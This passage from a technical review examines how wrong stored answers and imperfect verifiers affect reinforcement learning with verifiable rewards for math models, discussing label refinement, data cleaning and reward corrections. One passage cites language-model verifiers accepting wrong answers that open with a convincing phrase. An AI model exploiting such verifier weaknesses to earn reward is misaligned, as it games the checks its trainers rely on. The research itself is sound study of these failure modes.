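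The model's prediction for each problem was the most common answer among its attempts, and accuracy was the share of predictions that matched the true answer. With half of the stored answers wrong, accuracy at first rose at about the same rate on clean and mislabeled problems. It then kept rising on the clean problems but lagged on the mislabeled ones. With active noise, accuracy on both groups passed 60% in the early phase before leveling off.

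The early phase resembles the one in image networks, but the later lag is weaker evidence of memorization. With inactive noise, we would expect mislabeled problems to fall behind even if the model memorized nothing, because they provide no useful updates of their own.

Yang and colleagues attribute the early phase to shared parameters. An update that favors the correct answer to a clean problem also tends to favor correct answers to mislabeled ones. In their simplified model, the correct answer gains on an active wrong answer as long as the noise rate is below

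critical noise rate = γ · G(clean) / (γ · G(clean) + G(noisy))

Here γ measures how strongly learning carries over from clean to mislabeled problems, and the two G terms are the average sizes of the advantages. If these sizes are equal, the critical rate is 50% when γ = 1 and 20% when γ = 0.25. The argument is similar to the one about gradient cancellation in image networks, except that here the carry-over can be partial.

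The theorem assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one, which is doubtful for hard problems. The paper's check of this assumption compares accuracy on clean and mislabeled problems, not the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers to the same problem.

### Replacing suspect answers with the majority answer

Yang and colleagues use the early phase in a method called online label refinement. For the first five epochs, the model trains on the stored answers as they are. After that, the method uses the model's majority answer instead of the stored one if two conditions hold:

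- The share of attempts giving the majority answer has been rising, with a slope of more than 0.05 per epoch in a linear regression.
- The current majority answer is also the one that has most often been the majority answer so far.

For example, suppose two, three, three, four and five of the eight attempts give the same answer in successive epochs. The slope is then 0.0875, and both conditions hold. The method checks the conditions again at each epoch and goes back to the stored answer if either fails. Because the share of attempts that agree cannot exceed 1, the slope must shrink over a long history. Under the published formula, no problem could meet the threshold after 30 epochs.

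The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong answers | Inactive noise, GRPO | Inactive noise, with refinement | Active noise, GRPO | Active noise, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
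| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With 90% active noise, ordinary training made the model worse. At the other noise rates, it still improved the model considerably, but the stored answers may not have helped. A method that ignores them and rewards agreement with the majority reached 36.9%, slightly better than GRPO with half of the answers wrong.

When the refinement method selected a problem at 50% noise, the majority answer was correct more than 90% of the time. The size of the benefit is less certain. With 50% active noise, accuracy was 35.5% without refinement and 41.9% with it at the chosen slope threshold of 0.05, but 35.4% at a threshold of 0.025 and 36.8% at 0.075. Such a narrow peak suggests that part of the improvement was due to chance. With 4,000 training problems, the method added 3.6 points under active noise and 5.6 under inactive noise. On two models with eight billion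 parameters, it added only 0.3 to 1.2 points.

Small-loss selection often helps with mislabeled images, but in RLVR it lowered accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1% under 50% active noise. The loss in RLVR can be zero because every attempt is right or because every attempt is wrong. In either case the model learns nothing from the problem, so a low loss doesn't show that the stored answer is correct.

### A dispute over robustness

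Some earlier studies had suggested that RLVR hardly needs correct answers. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were supposedly all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, was within 5% of the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had rejected a correct answer because it was in a different format. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, then used a checking program and a second model to remove any answers that matched. A final manual check of 100 examples found no errors. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769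 problems with wrong answers.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems for three epochs (about 600 steps), using GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. The same model had generated the wrong answers, so this was mostly active noise. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was lower by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME (a difficult mathematics contest), and 8.5 points on AMC (an easier one).

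The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Learning the format may therefore explain much of the improvement models show after training on wrong answers, perhaps including some of the gains in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

Zhu and Kang conclude that RLVR had looked robust because some of the supposedly wrong answers in the data were correct. Their cleaning shows that the original description of the data was wrong. However, they report no training run on the uncleaned data with the same settings, which would be needed to measure how much the contamination mattered.

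They have a different objection to Lv and colleagues (2025), who found little harm when up to 40% of rewards were flipped at random. If each reward flips independently, a correct attempt still earns a reward 60% of the time and an incorrect one 40% of the time, so training favors correct attempts on average. If the stored answer is wrong, an accurate verifier rejects every correct attempt, so the error does not average out over more attempts.

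### Decline over several epochs

When all the stored answers were wrong, average benchmark accuracy peaked at about step 200, near the end of the first epoch, and then fell. With 50% noise, accuracy on AIME showed signs of collapse after about 400 steps, or two epochs. AIME accuracy kept improving when the model trained on correct answers.

At 50% noise, Zhu and Kang also tried five variants of GRPO, some designed for more stable training and one for noisy rewards. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct answers, and none beat ordinary GRPO trained on noisy answers by more than two points on every benchmark.

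The decline was not visible in the training reward, which was on average 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the correct ones, because the model already tended to produce those wrong answers. Its responses also became shorter and less varied. On AIME, they averaged 932 tokens after training on wrong answers only, compared with 1,343 after training on correct ones.

Random wrong answers did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the stored answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is surprising, since the model should rarely produce the assigned number, so most of these answers should be inactive. A possible explanation is that GRPO magnifies rare matches. If one of 16 attempts matches by chance, it gets an advantage of 3.87, so the few updates strongly reward guesses. Zhu and Kang also used no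 penalty for moving away from the original model, whereas Yang and colleagues used a small one.

Human mistakes also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters for ten epochs on either the original or the corrected examples. The models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on a corrected test set.

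### Verifiers that make mistakes

Rewards can be wrong even when the stored answer is right. A rule-based verifier may reject 12/36 because the stored answer is 1/3 (a false negative). A language model used as a verifier may accept a wrong answer because it sounds convincing (a false positive). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for responses that open with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

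They also cite a study in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based verifier rejected were correct. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, can be higher or lower than this. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, 38% corresponds to a false-negative rate of about 61% when half of all attempts are correct, and about 15% when 80% are correct.

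In their main simulations, Cai and colleagues used a false-positive rate a of 0.1 and a false-negative rate b of 0.2. A correct attempt then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. Their backward correction restores the true averages of 1 and 0:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

An accepted attempt gets about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. The forward correction uses only the false-negative rate, b. It gives accepted attempts a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Correct attempts then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so on average training only makes wrong attempts less likely. Cai and colleagues estimate b by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers.

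Both corrections only shift or rescale the reward. In the basic form of this kind of reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward does not change the average update, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes only the update's size. Under this noise model, uncorrected training therefore already moves in the right direction on average. Any benefit from the corrections must come from other effects, such as differences in step size or random variation.

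Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO's usual normalization could cancel the corrections entirely, so they leave it out. Their comparison with ordinary GRPO therefore changes both the normalization and the reward, and some of the improvement may come from removing the normalization.

They also tested the forward correction with real verifiers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the column for rechecked rejections, a small language model could overturn some of the rule-based verifier's rejections.

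| Model | Before training | Rule-based verifier | Language-model verifier | Rechecked rejections | Rechecking and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction added at most about two points to the results of the rule-based verifier. Using a language model as the only verifier gave much worse results, and for Llama they were worse than with no training.

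In another simulation, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the same response to a problem always got the same verdict. Training without correction lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. This suggests the correction can help even when errors depend on the response.

Zhu and Kang found no consistent benefit from the forward correction, even when they gave it the true noise rate. They applied GRPO's normalization to all the algorithms, which may have canceled the correction. The noise was also different, because a wrong stored answer makes the false-negative rate close to 100% on that problem, while the rate on the next problem may be close to zero. An average rate doesn't describe either problem accurately.

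### No recovery after the decline

None of these studies reports test error rising during training and then falling again. Zhu and Kang's runs come closest, because accuracy peaked and then fell. But training ended at about step 600, so it is unclear whether accuracy would have recovered with more training.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training problems leveled off and then rose again, but only after the refinement method began replacing stored answers. In the InstructGPT result, two measures disagreed and neither recovered.

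A second descent may also be less likely in RLVR than in image classification. Under the slow-learning explanation, image networks recover because clean examples keep producing updates until the network gets them right. In RLVR, a correct stored answer has no effect unless at least one of the model's attempts matches it.

When Zhu and Kang gave their model several attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower after training on wrong answers than before. If a model no longer finds the solution to a clean problem, repeating that problem will not help until updates from other problems enable the model to find the solution again.
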